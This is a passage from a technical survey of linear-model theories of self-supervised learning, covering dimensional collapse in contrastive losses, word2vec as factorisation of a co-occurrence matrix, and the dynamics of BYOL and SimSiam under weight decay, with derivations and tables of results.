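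Losses that have the same form when the weights are near zero can still produce different final spectra. For Gaussian data, and when $A$ and $E$ have the same eigenvectors, a direction with data variance $a$ and augmentation variance $e$ has embedding variance $a/(2(a+e))$ at the minimum of the truncated InfoNCE loss. A direction with $a=1$ and $e=0.25$ ends at 0.4, and one with $a=0.1$ and the same $e$ ends at 0.14. This contrastive spectrum depends on how well each direction survives augmentation, whereas the cross-correlation spectrum of Barlow Twins is flat. These values hold only for the truncated loss, because the weights at the minimum are too large to neglect the higher powers.

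## Contrastive losses in linear models, from image pairs to word embeddings

Expanding a loss in powers of the weights shows which directions start to grow, but the expansion becomes unreliable once the weights are large. Jing and colleagues, who found the zero eigenvalues in SimCLR's embeddings, kept the full InfoNCE loss and simplified the network. They analysed two linear models, one that loses directions because the augmentation is too strong and another that loses them because the network has an extra layer.

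### One layer under strong augmentation

The first model is a single weight matrix, so an image $x_i$ has the embedding $z_i=Wx_i$ and its other view $x_i'$ has $z_i'=Wx_i'$. The loss compares embeddings by squared distance and does not rescale them to unit length:

$$L=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2}} .$$

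Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the share of negative $j$ in the $i$-th denominator and $\alpha_{ii}$ the share of the positive pair. The shares for each image sum to 1, and a negative has a large share when its embedding lies close to $z_i$. A small change in the embeddings changes the $i$-th term of the loss by $(1-\alpha_{ii})$ times the change in $\frac12\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2$, minus $\alpha_{ij}$ times the change in $\frac12\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$ for each negative. For any input difference $\delta$, the gradient of $\frac12\lVert W\delta\rVert^2$ with respect to $W$ is $W\delta\delta^\top$. Adding these terms up gives the gradient flow

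$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1,$$

$$\Sigma_0=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_1=\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i-x_i')(x_i-x_i')^\top .$$

$\Sigma_0$ is a weighted data covariance built from differences between images, and $\Sigma_1$ is a weighted augmentation covariance built from differences between two views of the same image.

The shares change as $W$ changes, but if we hold them fixed, $X$ is constant and $W(t)=W(0)e^{Xt}$, so the model's response to an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\chi$ grows or shrinks as $e^{\chi t}$. Jing and colleagues prove that when a fixed $X$ has negative eigenvalues, some singular values of $W$ go to zero and the covariance matrix of the embeddings loses rank.

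Suppose that along each of two eigenvectors of $X$, the data variance is $a$ and the augmentation variance is $e$. Suppose also that the batch is large, all negatives have equal shares, and we average over images instead of summing. If $x_i$ is the unaltered image and only $x_i'$ carries augmentation noise, the mean squared difference along each eigenvector is $2a$ between different images and $e$ between the two views of the same image. Then $\chi=2a-e$, so a direction shrinks when its augmentation variance is more than twice its data variance.

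| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data variance $a$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Augmentation variance $e$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\chi$ with one view altered | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight at $t=1$, starting from 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.061 |
| $\chi$ with both views altered | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight at $t=1$, starting from 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

With one view altered, the variance of the image embeddings is initially 4 times as large along direction 1 as along direction 2, and 218 times as large by $t=1$.

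The last two rows describe the more usual case, in which both views carry independent noise. Different images differ by $2(a+e)$ and the two views by $2e$, so the noise cancels, leaving $\chi=2a$, and both directions grow. Ziyin and colleagues found the same cancellation when they expanded InfoNCE near zero weights. Unequal shares can still make a direction shrink for a while, because the loss gives more weight to negatives with nearby embeddings, which differ less than average. But as the weight along a direction approaches zero, the noise along it stops influencing the shares, and the noise terms cancel again. So if the noise is independent and additive, augmentation alone can't shrink a direction all the way to zero. A theorem with fixed $X$ leaves out this feedback.

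Crops and colour distortions are not additive noise, so the mechanism may still operate on real images. Jing and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulation with 16 input directions of equal data variance, where the augmentation affected only eight of them. Strong augmentation made singular values of the weight matrix fall to zero.

### Two layers under weak augmentation

The second model has two weight matrices, $z=W_2W_1x$, and augmentation weak enough that $X$ has only positive eigenvalues. In one layer, every direction would now grow. With two, the gradient for each matrix contains the other:

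$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top W_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^\top .$$

It follows that $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ never changes. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible next to the two products, so the products come to share their eigenvectors. Each output pattern of the first layer then feeds exactly one input pattern of the second. Jing and colleagues prove that the layers align in this way if $X$ stays positive definite, $W_2W_1$ never reaches zero and the final singular values are distinct.

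Once the layers are aligned, the $k$-th singular values of the two matrices, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\kappa\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\kappa\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,\qquad \kappa=v^\top Xv,$$

where $v$ is the matching input direction of the first layer. When the two are equal, $d\sigma/dt=\kappa\sigma^3$, and for constant $\kappa$ the solution is

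$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\sigma(0)}{\sqrt{1-2\kappa\,\sigma(0)^2\,t}} .$$

A larger singular value therefore grows faster even in relative terms. Suppose two directions have $\kappa=1$ and starting values of 0.2 and 0.1. At $t=12$ the first has reached 1.0 and the second only 0.115, so their ratio has risen from 2 to almost 9. The embedding variance scales with the fourth power of $\sigma$, so its ratio has risen from 16 to about 5,800. In a one-layer model with the same $\kappa$ for both directions, the ratio of the weights would have stayed at 2.

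In the linear Barlow Twins model, a mode's critical time depends only logarithmically on its starting size. With the contrastive loss, the time to grow large is proportional to $1/\sigma(0)^2$, so halving the starting size quadruples that time. The random starting weights therefore have much more influence, relative to the data, on which directions appear first.

The slow directions never shrink, since $\kappa$ is positive. They stay small only if training ends early or $X$ falls towards zero as the images separate, and the theorem doesn't quantify either condition. Jing and colleagues nevertheless describe the outcome as a low-rank covariance matrix, and in their simulations the smallest singular values did lag far behind the largest. Deeper linear networks lost more directions, and networks with ReLU nonlinearities showed a similar effect. Jing and colleagues used the theory to design DirectCLR,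 which trains without a projector.

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, object that the causes had been investigated only in toy examples. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The singular values of the encoder's covariance matrix dropped sharply without a projector and much more gently with one. Their own theory also replaces layers with linear maps, but only the last two layers of the encoder and those of the projector, and it treats everything below as a black box.

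Either of Jing et al.'s mechanisms could produce the drop they measured, and so could a large learning rate, to which *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) attributes dimensional collapse. In that paper's account, the repulsion between negatives overshoots, which shifts the mean of the embeddings, and the InfoNCE gradient vanishes once all embeddings lie on one line. Jing et al.'s models use gradient flow, which has no step size, so neither could show this effect. Telling the three apart would require varying augmentation, depth and learning rate separately.

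### Contrastive learning as principal component analysis

The difference of two covariances is not peculiar to InfoNCE. Tian (2022), in *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization*, considers a family of losses that pull views together and push different images apart, including InfoNCE and several triplet losses. For any differentiable network, a gradient step that lowers such a loss is also a step that raises

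$$\mathcal E_\alpha=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbb C_\alpha[z],$$

where $\mathbb C_\alpha[z]$ is the same weighted difference of covariances as $X$, computed on the embeddings instead of the inputs. The pair weights $\alpha$ depend on the current embeddings, but the gradient treats them as constants. For exponential losses such as InfoNCE, the weights themselves minimise $\mathcal E_\alpha$ minus an entropy term. Training therefore alternates between two steps. The network spreads different images apart, and the weights shift towards the pairs it has failed to separate.

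A linear network $z=Wx$ is trained to maximise $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(WXW^\top)$. If the rows of $W$ must be perpendicular unit vectors, the maximum is reached when they are the top eigenvectors of $X$. This is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, with $X$ in place of the ordinary covariance matrix. Unlike a covariance matrix, $X$ can have negative eigenvalues, and using the corresponding directions lowers the objective.

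Real networks do not force $W$ to have perpendicular rows, but they usually normalise their outputs. Tian proves that under gradient flow this keeps the total squared weight of each layer below the normalisation constant. Under this constraint, almost every local maximum is global and its weight matrices all have rank 1, so the network keeps only the top eigenvector of $X$. In a simulated five-layer linear network, the largest singular value of each weight matrix went to 1 and the second largest decayed to 0.

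The reason is easiest to see with one layer. Suppose $X$ has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the squared weights must sum to 1. If a share $p$ goes to the first direction, the objective is $\frac12(1.5p+0.5(1-p))$. This is largest at $p=1$, because squared weight on the second direction adds less to the objective than the same amount on the first.

Tian's theorem assumes that the top eigenvalue of $X$ is positive, that one matrix built from the upper layers has a unique largest eigenvalue, and that the pair weights $\alpha$ never change. The last assumption matters most. For example, suppose four images lie at $(\pm2,\pm1)$ in a two-dimensional input space, without augmentation. With equal pair weights, $X$ has eigenvalues of 10.7 per image along the first axis and 2.7 along the second, so the linear network keeps only the first axis. The images at $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ then have identical embeddings.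 With a temperature of 1, almost all the weight moves to such pairs, and the eigenvalues become 0.01 along the first axis and 4.0 along the second, which the network had discarded.

So the rank-1 result describes what the network would do if it had unlimited time between updates of the weights. Tian acknowledges that adversarial weights may prevent a rank-1 solution and leaves the joint dynamics to later work. Nonlinearity also changes the result. In a two-layer ReLU network, under a restrictive model of sparse data, a single hidden unit converges to one component of the data, which depends on its initial weights. With several hidden units, the first layer can have a rank above 1. General nonlinear networks have no fixed input matrix $X$.

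Tian's experiments compare the downstream accuracy of different rules for choosing the pair weights. The best rule reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 after 500 epochs, against 87.9% for InfoNCE. The experiments do not test whether deep networks find the top eigenvectors.

### Word2vec as matrix factorisation

Word embeddings allow a more direct test. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word in a vocabulary a vector and trains the vectors contrastively, with words that occur near each other in a text as positive pairs and independently drawn words as negative pairs. If $s=w_i\cdot w_j$ is the inner product of two word vectors, a positive pair contributes $\log(1+e^{-s})$ to the loss and a negative pair $\log(1+e^{s})$. These terms are weighted by $\Psi^+_{ij}$ and $\Psi^-_{ij}$ respectively, to account for practical adjustments such as discarding some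 occurrences of very common words.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if the word vectors can have any number of entries, the inner products that minimise the loss equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the words, up to the weights. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. In practice, 10,000 words might have vectors with only 200 entries each, which cannot reproduce the full PMI matrix. The result does not determine which approximation training finds.

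Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a close relative of word2vec. They give each word one vector instead of word2vec's two, and replace the loss with its expansion around zero weights, $\log(1+e^{-s})\approx\log2-s/2+s^2/8$. Let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. With $p=\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}$ and $q=\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j$, the pair's contribution, doubled and without its constant, is

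$$p\Big(\frac{s^2}{4}-s\Big)+q\Big(\frac{s^2}{4}+s\Big)=\frac{p+q}{4}\,\big(s-M^\star_{ij}\big)^2+\text{const},\qquad M^\star_{ij}=\frac{2(p-q)}{p+q}.$$

The vectors are thus fitting a target matrix $M^\star$ that anyone can compute by counting words. When the two weights are equal, each entry depends only on the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence:

| Observed ÷ chance | $M^\star$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
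| 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.1 | −1.64 | −2.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

$M^\star$ and PMI agree closely for ratios near 1, but $M^\star$ stays between −2 and 2. This bound keeps a fit to $M^\star$ from using much of its capacity on pairs that rarely or never occur together, as a least-squares fit to PMI does.

One more condition makes the problem solvable. If the weights make $p+q$ equal to the same constant $g$ for every pair, the loss becomes

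$$L=\frac g4\,\lVert WW^\top-M^\star\rVert^2+\text{const},$$

where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors. The best $W$ with $d$ columns consists of the top $d$ eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation of the embedding space. For general weights, the task is a weighted matrix factorisation, which is NP-hard.

### The order in which the eigenmodes appear

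Karkada and colleagues scale time so that $dW/dt=\frac12(M^\star-WW^\top)W$. If the starting weights line up with the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each mode has its own equation. With $u_k$ for the squared singular value of $W$ along the $k$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ for the eigenvalue,

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=u_k(\lambda_k-u_k),\qquad u_k(t)=\frac{\lambda_k}{1+\left(\frac{\lambda_k}{u_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-\lambda_kt}} .$$

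This is Saxe's logistic curve on a different time scale. Mode $k$ reaches half its final size at about $\tau_k=\frac1{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{u_k(0)}$. It ends at $\lambda_k$, so the final spectrum reproduces the leading eigenvalues of the target. Agreement with this spectrum is more informative than agreement with the flat spectrum of Barlow Twins.

In the limit of vanishing initial weights, a random start leads to the same path, up to a rotation. The derivation of this step is incomplete, as it is for Simon's Barlow Twins model. Karkada and colleagues drop terms that become small and conjecture that these can be bounded rigorously. The argument needs no assumption about the data, such as whitened inputs.

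The model learns its modes one at a time, so stopping early has the same effect as choosing a shorter vector. A fully trained 50-dimensional model matches a larger model stopped after learning its 50th mode.

### Comparison with real word2vec

Karkada and colleagues trained both their model and word2vec on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and vectors of 200 numbers. They also directly factorised the matrices $M^\star$, PMI, and positive PMI (PPMI), which is PMI with negative entries set to zero.

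| Test | word2vec | Trained model | $M^\star$ factorised | PPMI factorised | PMI factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies completed | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| Word similarity, MEN | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| Word similarity, WordSim353 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

The analogy test consists of puzzles such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which the program answers by adding and subtracting vectors. The other two tests measure the rank correlation between the model's similarities and people's ratings. Word2vec and PPMI score almost the same on those two tests but differ by 17 points on analogies. $M^\star$, which requires only word counts and a standard eigenvalue routine, comes within 2 points of word2vec.

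Similar scores and matching loss curves could come from different representations, so Karkada and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. In both word2vec and the trained model, the words closest to the first principal component were personal names, those closest to the second were about government, and those closest to the third were about geography. The 11th, 12th and 13th components of word2vec matched the 10th, 11th and 12th of the model. In the PPMI factorisation, the words closest to the first and second components were both lists of names. Measuring the overlap between the learned directions confirmed that the model is closer to word2vec than PPMI is. By the 100th component, the word lists no longer made sense for any of the methods.

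The evidence for the sequence claim is less clear. The trained model's singular values followed the predicted curves closely, including their timing, even though training used small random batches, finite steps and starting weights that were not tiny. Word2vec's singular values matched only qualitatively, and its directions mixed somewhat over time. In a separate experiment on 41 million words, Karkada and colleagues introduced their two simplifications one at a time. The expanded loss hardly changed the curves and stopped the weights from diverging late in training. The constant pair weighting produced the clear separation between modes. Ordinary word2vec settings make this weighting approximately constant, but their different sampling of negatives breaks the symmetry it requires.

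Whether these models learn in steps depends on how the loss weights errors, as well as on the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model of next-word prediction. With squared error, orthogonal inputs and small initial weights, its modes follow Saxe's closed-form curves. With a particular weighted squared error, the model learns all its modes simultaneously.

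Solving the model in terms of word counts also helps explain why analogies work. Karkada and colleagues collected difference vectors such as "went" minus "going" and found that a few leading eigenvectors accounted for most of each vector's useful part. As the model learns more modes, it first captures more of this shared signal and then adds mostly noise. Analogy scores often stay high anyway because the words also move further apart.

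Later papers use the eigenvectors to predict how words are arranged. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement from symmetries in co-occurrence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how co-occurrence falls with distance in a tree of concepts. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) instead diagonalises the plain ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence and compares the eigenvalues of a synthetic model with those from Wikipedia.

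### Graph embeddings without a bottleneck

In the word model, the number of dimensions in the vectors limits how many modes training can keep. With enough dimensions and time, training on squared error would fit every mode with a positive eigenvalue. Training on a softmax loss can behave differently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with one vector per node of a small graph to predict each node's neighbours. The model resembles Node2Vec, which applies word2vec to graphs, but uses the cross-entropy loss of modern language models. The vectors have 100 dimensions, many more than the graph has nodes, and training uses no regularisation.

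The embeddings still converged to a few leading eigenvectors of the negative graph Laplacian, which is the matrix of connections minus a diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours. These eigenvectors vary slowly across the graph, so they reflect its overall shape, although the training data contained only single edges. For a ring of nodes, the model learned only a two-dimensional embedding.

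The embedding matrix $V$ follows $dV/dt=\eta\,C(t)V$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ changes as the predictions change. During training, $V$ lost its components along the lower eigenvectors, while $C$ went to zero along the leading ones that remained, so $CV$ vanished and learning stopped. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support this account with measurements on small graphs and a partial proof, but leave open the exact end point and the rate of convergence. The final spectrum was even more concentrated on the top modes than the eigenvalues of the graph matrix would suggest. A solution for the squared loss can therefore give roughly the right directions but the wrong final spectrum for cross-entropy.

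### Why words are an easy case

Word2vec is already a two-layer linear network. Its input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the word's position and zeros elsewhere, and its only operations are a lookup and an inner product. Karkada and colleagues therefore had to approximate the loss and the pair weights, but not the architecture. One-hot inputs are also perpendicular to each other, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The loss acts directly on the word vectors people use, with no projector in between, so the theory applies to those vectors.

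The same expansion turns the SimCLR loss into a matrix factorisation if the network behaves like a linearised model. Karkada and colleagues suggest that this explains the stepwise learning Simon and colleagues saw with SimCLR. They add that when the inputs are not one-hot, a closed-form solution would need an equivalent of their weighting condition, and perhaps whitened data. The argument therefore makes steps plausible for images but does not give their critical times.

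Adding layers causes a more basic difficulty, because modes that evolved separately begin to affect one another. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), which models how networks combine stored facts, obtains a closed-form trajectory for shallow networks but must integrate the coupled equations numerically for deeper ones.

Deeper networks can also reach solutions that the two-layer model cannot express. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained Transformers, the architecture of modern language models, on the same kind of graph data, the embeddings showed a similar but less orderly geometry. With an extra trainable layer, a network can store each edge in a lookup table and leave the embeddings random. On a tiny graph, gradient descent formed such a table in two steps but took about 100 to form the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a two-layer analysis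 does not address the competition between these two ways of storing the data.

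## Linear models with a predictor and no negative examples

Barlow Twins and the contrastive losses contain a term that keeps the embeddings from shrinking to a point. BYOL and SimSiam have no such term, so a linear theory has to follow the path of training instead of finding the minimum of the loss. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) worked out that path for a linear version of BYOL in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*.

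### Three coupled equations

In their model the online network is a matrix $W$, the predictor is a square matrix $W_p$, and the target network is a matrix $W_a$ that slowly follows $W$. For two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same image, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert W_pWx_1-\mathrm{sg}(W_ax_2)\rVert^2,$$

where sg marks the stop-gradient. Two matrices describe the data, which have mean zero. As in Ziyin's expansion of InfoNCE, $A$ is the covariance of the images after averaging over augmentations, and $E$ is the covariance that augmentation adds around each average. A single view has covariance $A+E$, while the covariance between two independent views is $A$. With weight decay $\eta$, the gradient flow is

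$$\frac{dW_p}{dt}=\alpha_p\,R\,W^\top-\eta W_p,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=W_p^\top R-\eta W,\qquad \frac{dW_a}{dt}=\beta\,(W-W_a),$$

$$R=W_aA-W_pW(A+E).$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\beta$ sets how fast the target follows the encoder. $R$ measures the part of the target that the predictor could still predict from its input. SimSiam is the special case in which $W_a=W$ at all times, so the last flow equation drops out.

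When the input and output are both scalars, the matrices become scalars $w$, $w_p$, $w_a$, $a$ and $e$, and the encoder follows $dw/dt=w_p\,[w_aa-w_pw(a+e)]-\eta w$. As in Saxe's two-layer network, the encoder's gradient contains the predictor and vice versa, so neither can grow while the other is zero.

The same equations show why the two methods need their odd ingredients. If we remove the stop-gradient from SimSiam, the encoder follows

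$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\left[e\,(w_p^2+1)+a\,(w_p-1)^2+\eta\right]w .$$

No term in the bracket can be negative, so $w$ can only shrink. If we keep the stop-gradient but fix the predictor at $w_p=1$, then $dw/dt=-(e+\eta)w$ and $w$ also shrinks. Tian and colleagues prove both results for matrices. The first result matches the collapse Chen and He saw when they removed the stop-gradient from a deep network.

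Training also ties the encoder to the predictor. Combining their two equations gives

$$WW^\top=\frac{1}{\alpha_p}W_p^\top W_p+e^{-2\eta t}\,C_0,$$

where $C_0$ depends only on the starting weights. The predictor therefore cannot do all the learning while the encoder stays small, unless $\alpha_p$ is very large. Weight decay gradually erases the influence of the start.

### The assumptions that separate the modes

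The matrix equations have no general solution, so Tian and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions.

- The data and the augmentation are isotropic, meaning equal in every direction: $A=I$ and $E=\sigma^2I$.
- The target network is always a multiple of the online network, $W_a=\tau W$, where $\tau$ changes over time. It falls when $W$ grows quickly, because the target lags behind, and approaches 1 when $W$ settles.
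- The predictor is a symmetric matrix, and its gradient flow keeps it symmetric.

Let $F=WW^\top$, the cross-view correlation matrix of the embeddings. Two symmetric matrices have the same eigenvectors exactly when the order of multiplication does not matter, so $D=FW_p-W_pF$ measures how far the predictor is from sharing the eigenvectors of the embeddings. Under the three assumptions it follows

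$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-(DK+KD),\qquad K=(1+\sigma^2)\left(\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}F+W_p^2\right)-\tau W_p+\tfrac32\eta I .$$

If the eigenvalues of $K$ stay above some positive number $k_0$, then $D$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2k_0t}$ and the eigenvectors align. Tian and colleagues also observed this alignment in a ResNet-18.

Once aligned, the eigenvectors stop moving, and each mode has its own equations for the predictor eigenvalue $p$ and the embedding eigenvalue $s$:

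$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\alpha_p s\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-\eta p,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=2ps\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-2\eta s,$$

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt}=\beta(1-\tau)-\frac{\tau}{2s}\frac{ds}{dt}.$$

The assumption of a single $\tau$ for the whole matrix is not quite consistent with the result, because one value cannot satisfy the last equation for two modes that grow at different rates. The solution that Tian and colleagues then derive has a separate $\tau$ for each mode. In their simulations of the isotropic model, the proportional-target assumption was still a fair approximation. The normalised correlation between $W_a$ and $W$ stayed near 0.9 even with a slow target and strong weight decay.

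The symmetry assumption matters more. Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a linear predictor for 100 epochs on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs. With the moving average, accuracy was 75.1% for a symmetric predictor and 74.5% for an unconstrained one. Without the moving average, the symmetric predictor fell to 36.6%, while the unconstrained one still reached 72.9%. In the theory, the symmetric predictor fails because the term $-\tau W_p$ dominates $K$ when $p$ is small, $\tau=1$ and weight decay is weak. $K$ then has negative eigenvalues, and any misalignment grows. A moving average makes $\tau$ small early on, which weakens that term. The theory does not explain why the unconstrained predictor still works without a moving average, and Tian and colleagues leave that case to later work.

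### Fixed points under weight decay

With weight decay, every mode drifts towards the curve $s=p^2/\alpha_p$. On that curve the predictor eigenvalue follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\left[\tau p-(1+\sigma^2)p^2-\eta\right].$$

The bracket is zero at

$$p_\pm=\frac{\tau}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\left[1\pm\sqrt{1-\frac{4\eta}{\tau^2}(1+\sigma^2)}\,\right].$$

A mode that starts below $p_-$ shrinks to zero, and one that starts above it settles at $p_+$. For an augmentation variance of 0.25, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha_p=1$:

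| Weight decay $\eta$ | Threshold $p_-$ | Stable value $p_+$ | Embedding eigenvalue $s=p_+^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Above $\eta=0.2$ the square root has no real value and every mode collapses, whatever its starting size. As weight decay increases, the surviving eigenvalue falls to 0.16 and then jumps to zero. In the linear Barlow Twins model, weight decay instead lowers the final eigenvalue continuously to zero.

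Collapse is also a greater risk here than in the earlier models. Zero is stable for every positive $\eta$, so a mode has to start large enough to avoid decaying to zero, whereas in the linear Barlow Twins model a direction with enough cross-view correlation grows from any small nonzero start.

A slow moving average makes this problem worse but helps alignment. With $\eta=0.1$, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the threshold from 0.117 to 0.17 and lowers the stable value from 0.68 to 0.47. Below $\tau=0.71$, no mode survives. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=1$, however, alignment fails for $p$ between about 0.015 and 0.52, a range that every growing mode must cross. At that weight decay, a $\tau$ between 0.22 and 0.34 allows both growth and alignment at every $p$ along the way. Tian and colleagues therefore describe the moving average as an automatic curriculum, which sets a low target at first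 and raises it as $\tau$ approaches 1.

Without weight decay, the predictor still converges to a fixed value, $p_{\text{end}}=\tau/(1+\sigma^2)$, or 0.8 in this example, which is the best linear prediction of one noisy view from another. The encoder's final eigenvalue, $s(0)+(p_{\text{end}}^2-p(0)^2)/\alpha_p$, depends on the starting values and on how fast the predictor learns. For a small start it is about 0.64 when $\alpha_p=1$ but only 0.064 when $\alpha_p=10$, because a predictor that learns too fast reaches its final value before the encoder has grown much.

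### What isotropic data removes

All modes of the isotropic model follow the same equation and differ only in their starting values, so the data cannot determine the order in which they are learned. With no weight decay, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha_p=1$, three modes that start at $p$ values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 reach 0.4, half their final size, at times of about 52, 103 and 204. The eigenvalues would show clear steps, but their order would come entirely from the random starting weights. The sequence claim can therefore hold in a model where the identity claim has no content.

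With weight decay, the starting values also determine which modes stay above zero. At $\eta=0.1$, modes that start above 0.117 end with an embedding eigenvalue of 0.47 and the rest end at zero. The spectrum therefore has two levels, and where it drops depends on the starting weights.

Tian and colleagues treat unequal directions in an appendix. If $A$ and $E$ have the same eigenvectors and the starting weights line up with them, each direction follows the one-number equations with its own data variance $a$ and augmentation variance $e$. For SimSiam with $\alpha_p=1$ and $w_p=w$, which remains true once it holds,

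$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2\left[a-(a+e)w\right]-\eta w .$$

Without weight decay, a small weight $w(0)$ becomes large after a time of roughly $1/(a\,w(0))$. A direction with ten times the data variance therefore grows ten times sooner from the same starting weight, but a starting weight ten times smaller cancels this advantage. Starting size affects the order in which directions grow far more here than in the linear Barlow Twins model.

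The predictor's eigenvalue in each direction ends at $a/(a+e)$, the fraction of a view's variance that the other view shares. With $e=0.25$, this is 0.8 for a direction with $a=1$ and 0.29 for one with $a=0.1$. Apart from a factor of one half, these predictor eigenvalues equal the embedding variances at the minimum of Ziyin's truncated InfoNCE loss.

### Weight decay as a filter

*Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves which directions the model keeps when augmentation perturbs only some of them. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in a nuisance subspace and leaves the remaining directions, the invariant subspace, unchanged.

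They do not train the predictor. They set it at every moment to $W_p=(WW^\top)^\alpha$ for a chosen power $\alpha$, a procedure that includes DirectPred, the training method Tian and colleagues derived from their theory. The encoder starts at a multiple of the identity, $W=\delta I$, and the target equals the encoder. All eigenvalues of $W$ in the nuisance subspace then share one value $\lambda_B$, and all those in the invariant subspace share another, $\lambda_S$. For $\alpha=\frac12$ and positive values,

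$$\frac{d\lambda_B}{dt}=\lambda_B\left[\lambda_B-(1+\sigma^2)\lambda_B^2-\eta\right],\qquad \frac{d\lambda_S}{dt}=\lambda_S\left[\lambda_S-\lambda_S^2-\eta\right].$$

These are the equation for $p$ above, first with augmentation noise and then without. The nuisance directions collapse from any initialization if the weight decay $\eta$ exceeds $1/(4(1+\sigma^2))$. The invariant directions survive if $\eta<1/4$ and $\delta$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-4\eta})/2$. When $\eta$ is between these two thresholds and $\delta$ is large enough, $W$ converges to a multiple of the projection onto the invariant subspace.

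With a nuisance variance of 1, the window for $\eta$ runs from 0.125 to 0.25. At $\eta=0.2$, an encoder that starts above 0.276 keeps the invariant directions at 0.724 and loses the nuisance directions. At $\eta=0.1$, an encoder that starts high enough keeps the invariant directions at 0.89 and the nuisance directions at 0.36.

According to the theorem, weight decay $\eta$ removes directions whose augmentation variance exceeds $1/(4\eta)-1$, which is 0.25 at $\eta=0.2$ and 1.5 at $\eta=0.1$. Wang and colleagues also prove that the result holds when the number of unlabelled samples is polynomial in the input dimension. A later regression task that depends only on $r$ invariant directions then needs a number of labelled examples proportional to $r$, not to the input dimension.

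This clean reading depends on equal data variance. Adding weight decay to the appendix model of Tian and colleagues, a direction can survive only if

$$\eta<\frac{a^2}{4(a+e)} .$$

At $\eta=0.2$, a direction with $a=1$ and $e=0.2$ can survive, since its limit is 0.208. A direction with $a=0.5$ that augmentation does not affect has a limit of 0.125, so it collapses. Weight decay therefore removes faint directions as well as noisy ones, even though a faint direction can be useful for a later task.

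Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks that a filter would produce. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a predictor set by formula, networks trained with stronger weight decay had fewer sizeable eigenvalues. On STL-10, accuracy was 71.9% without weight decay, 77.8% with weight decay of 0.0004 and 58.1% with 0.01. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the lost directions were the ones most sensitive to augmentation, as the theorem claims.

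### Euclidean and cosine losses

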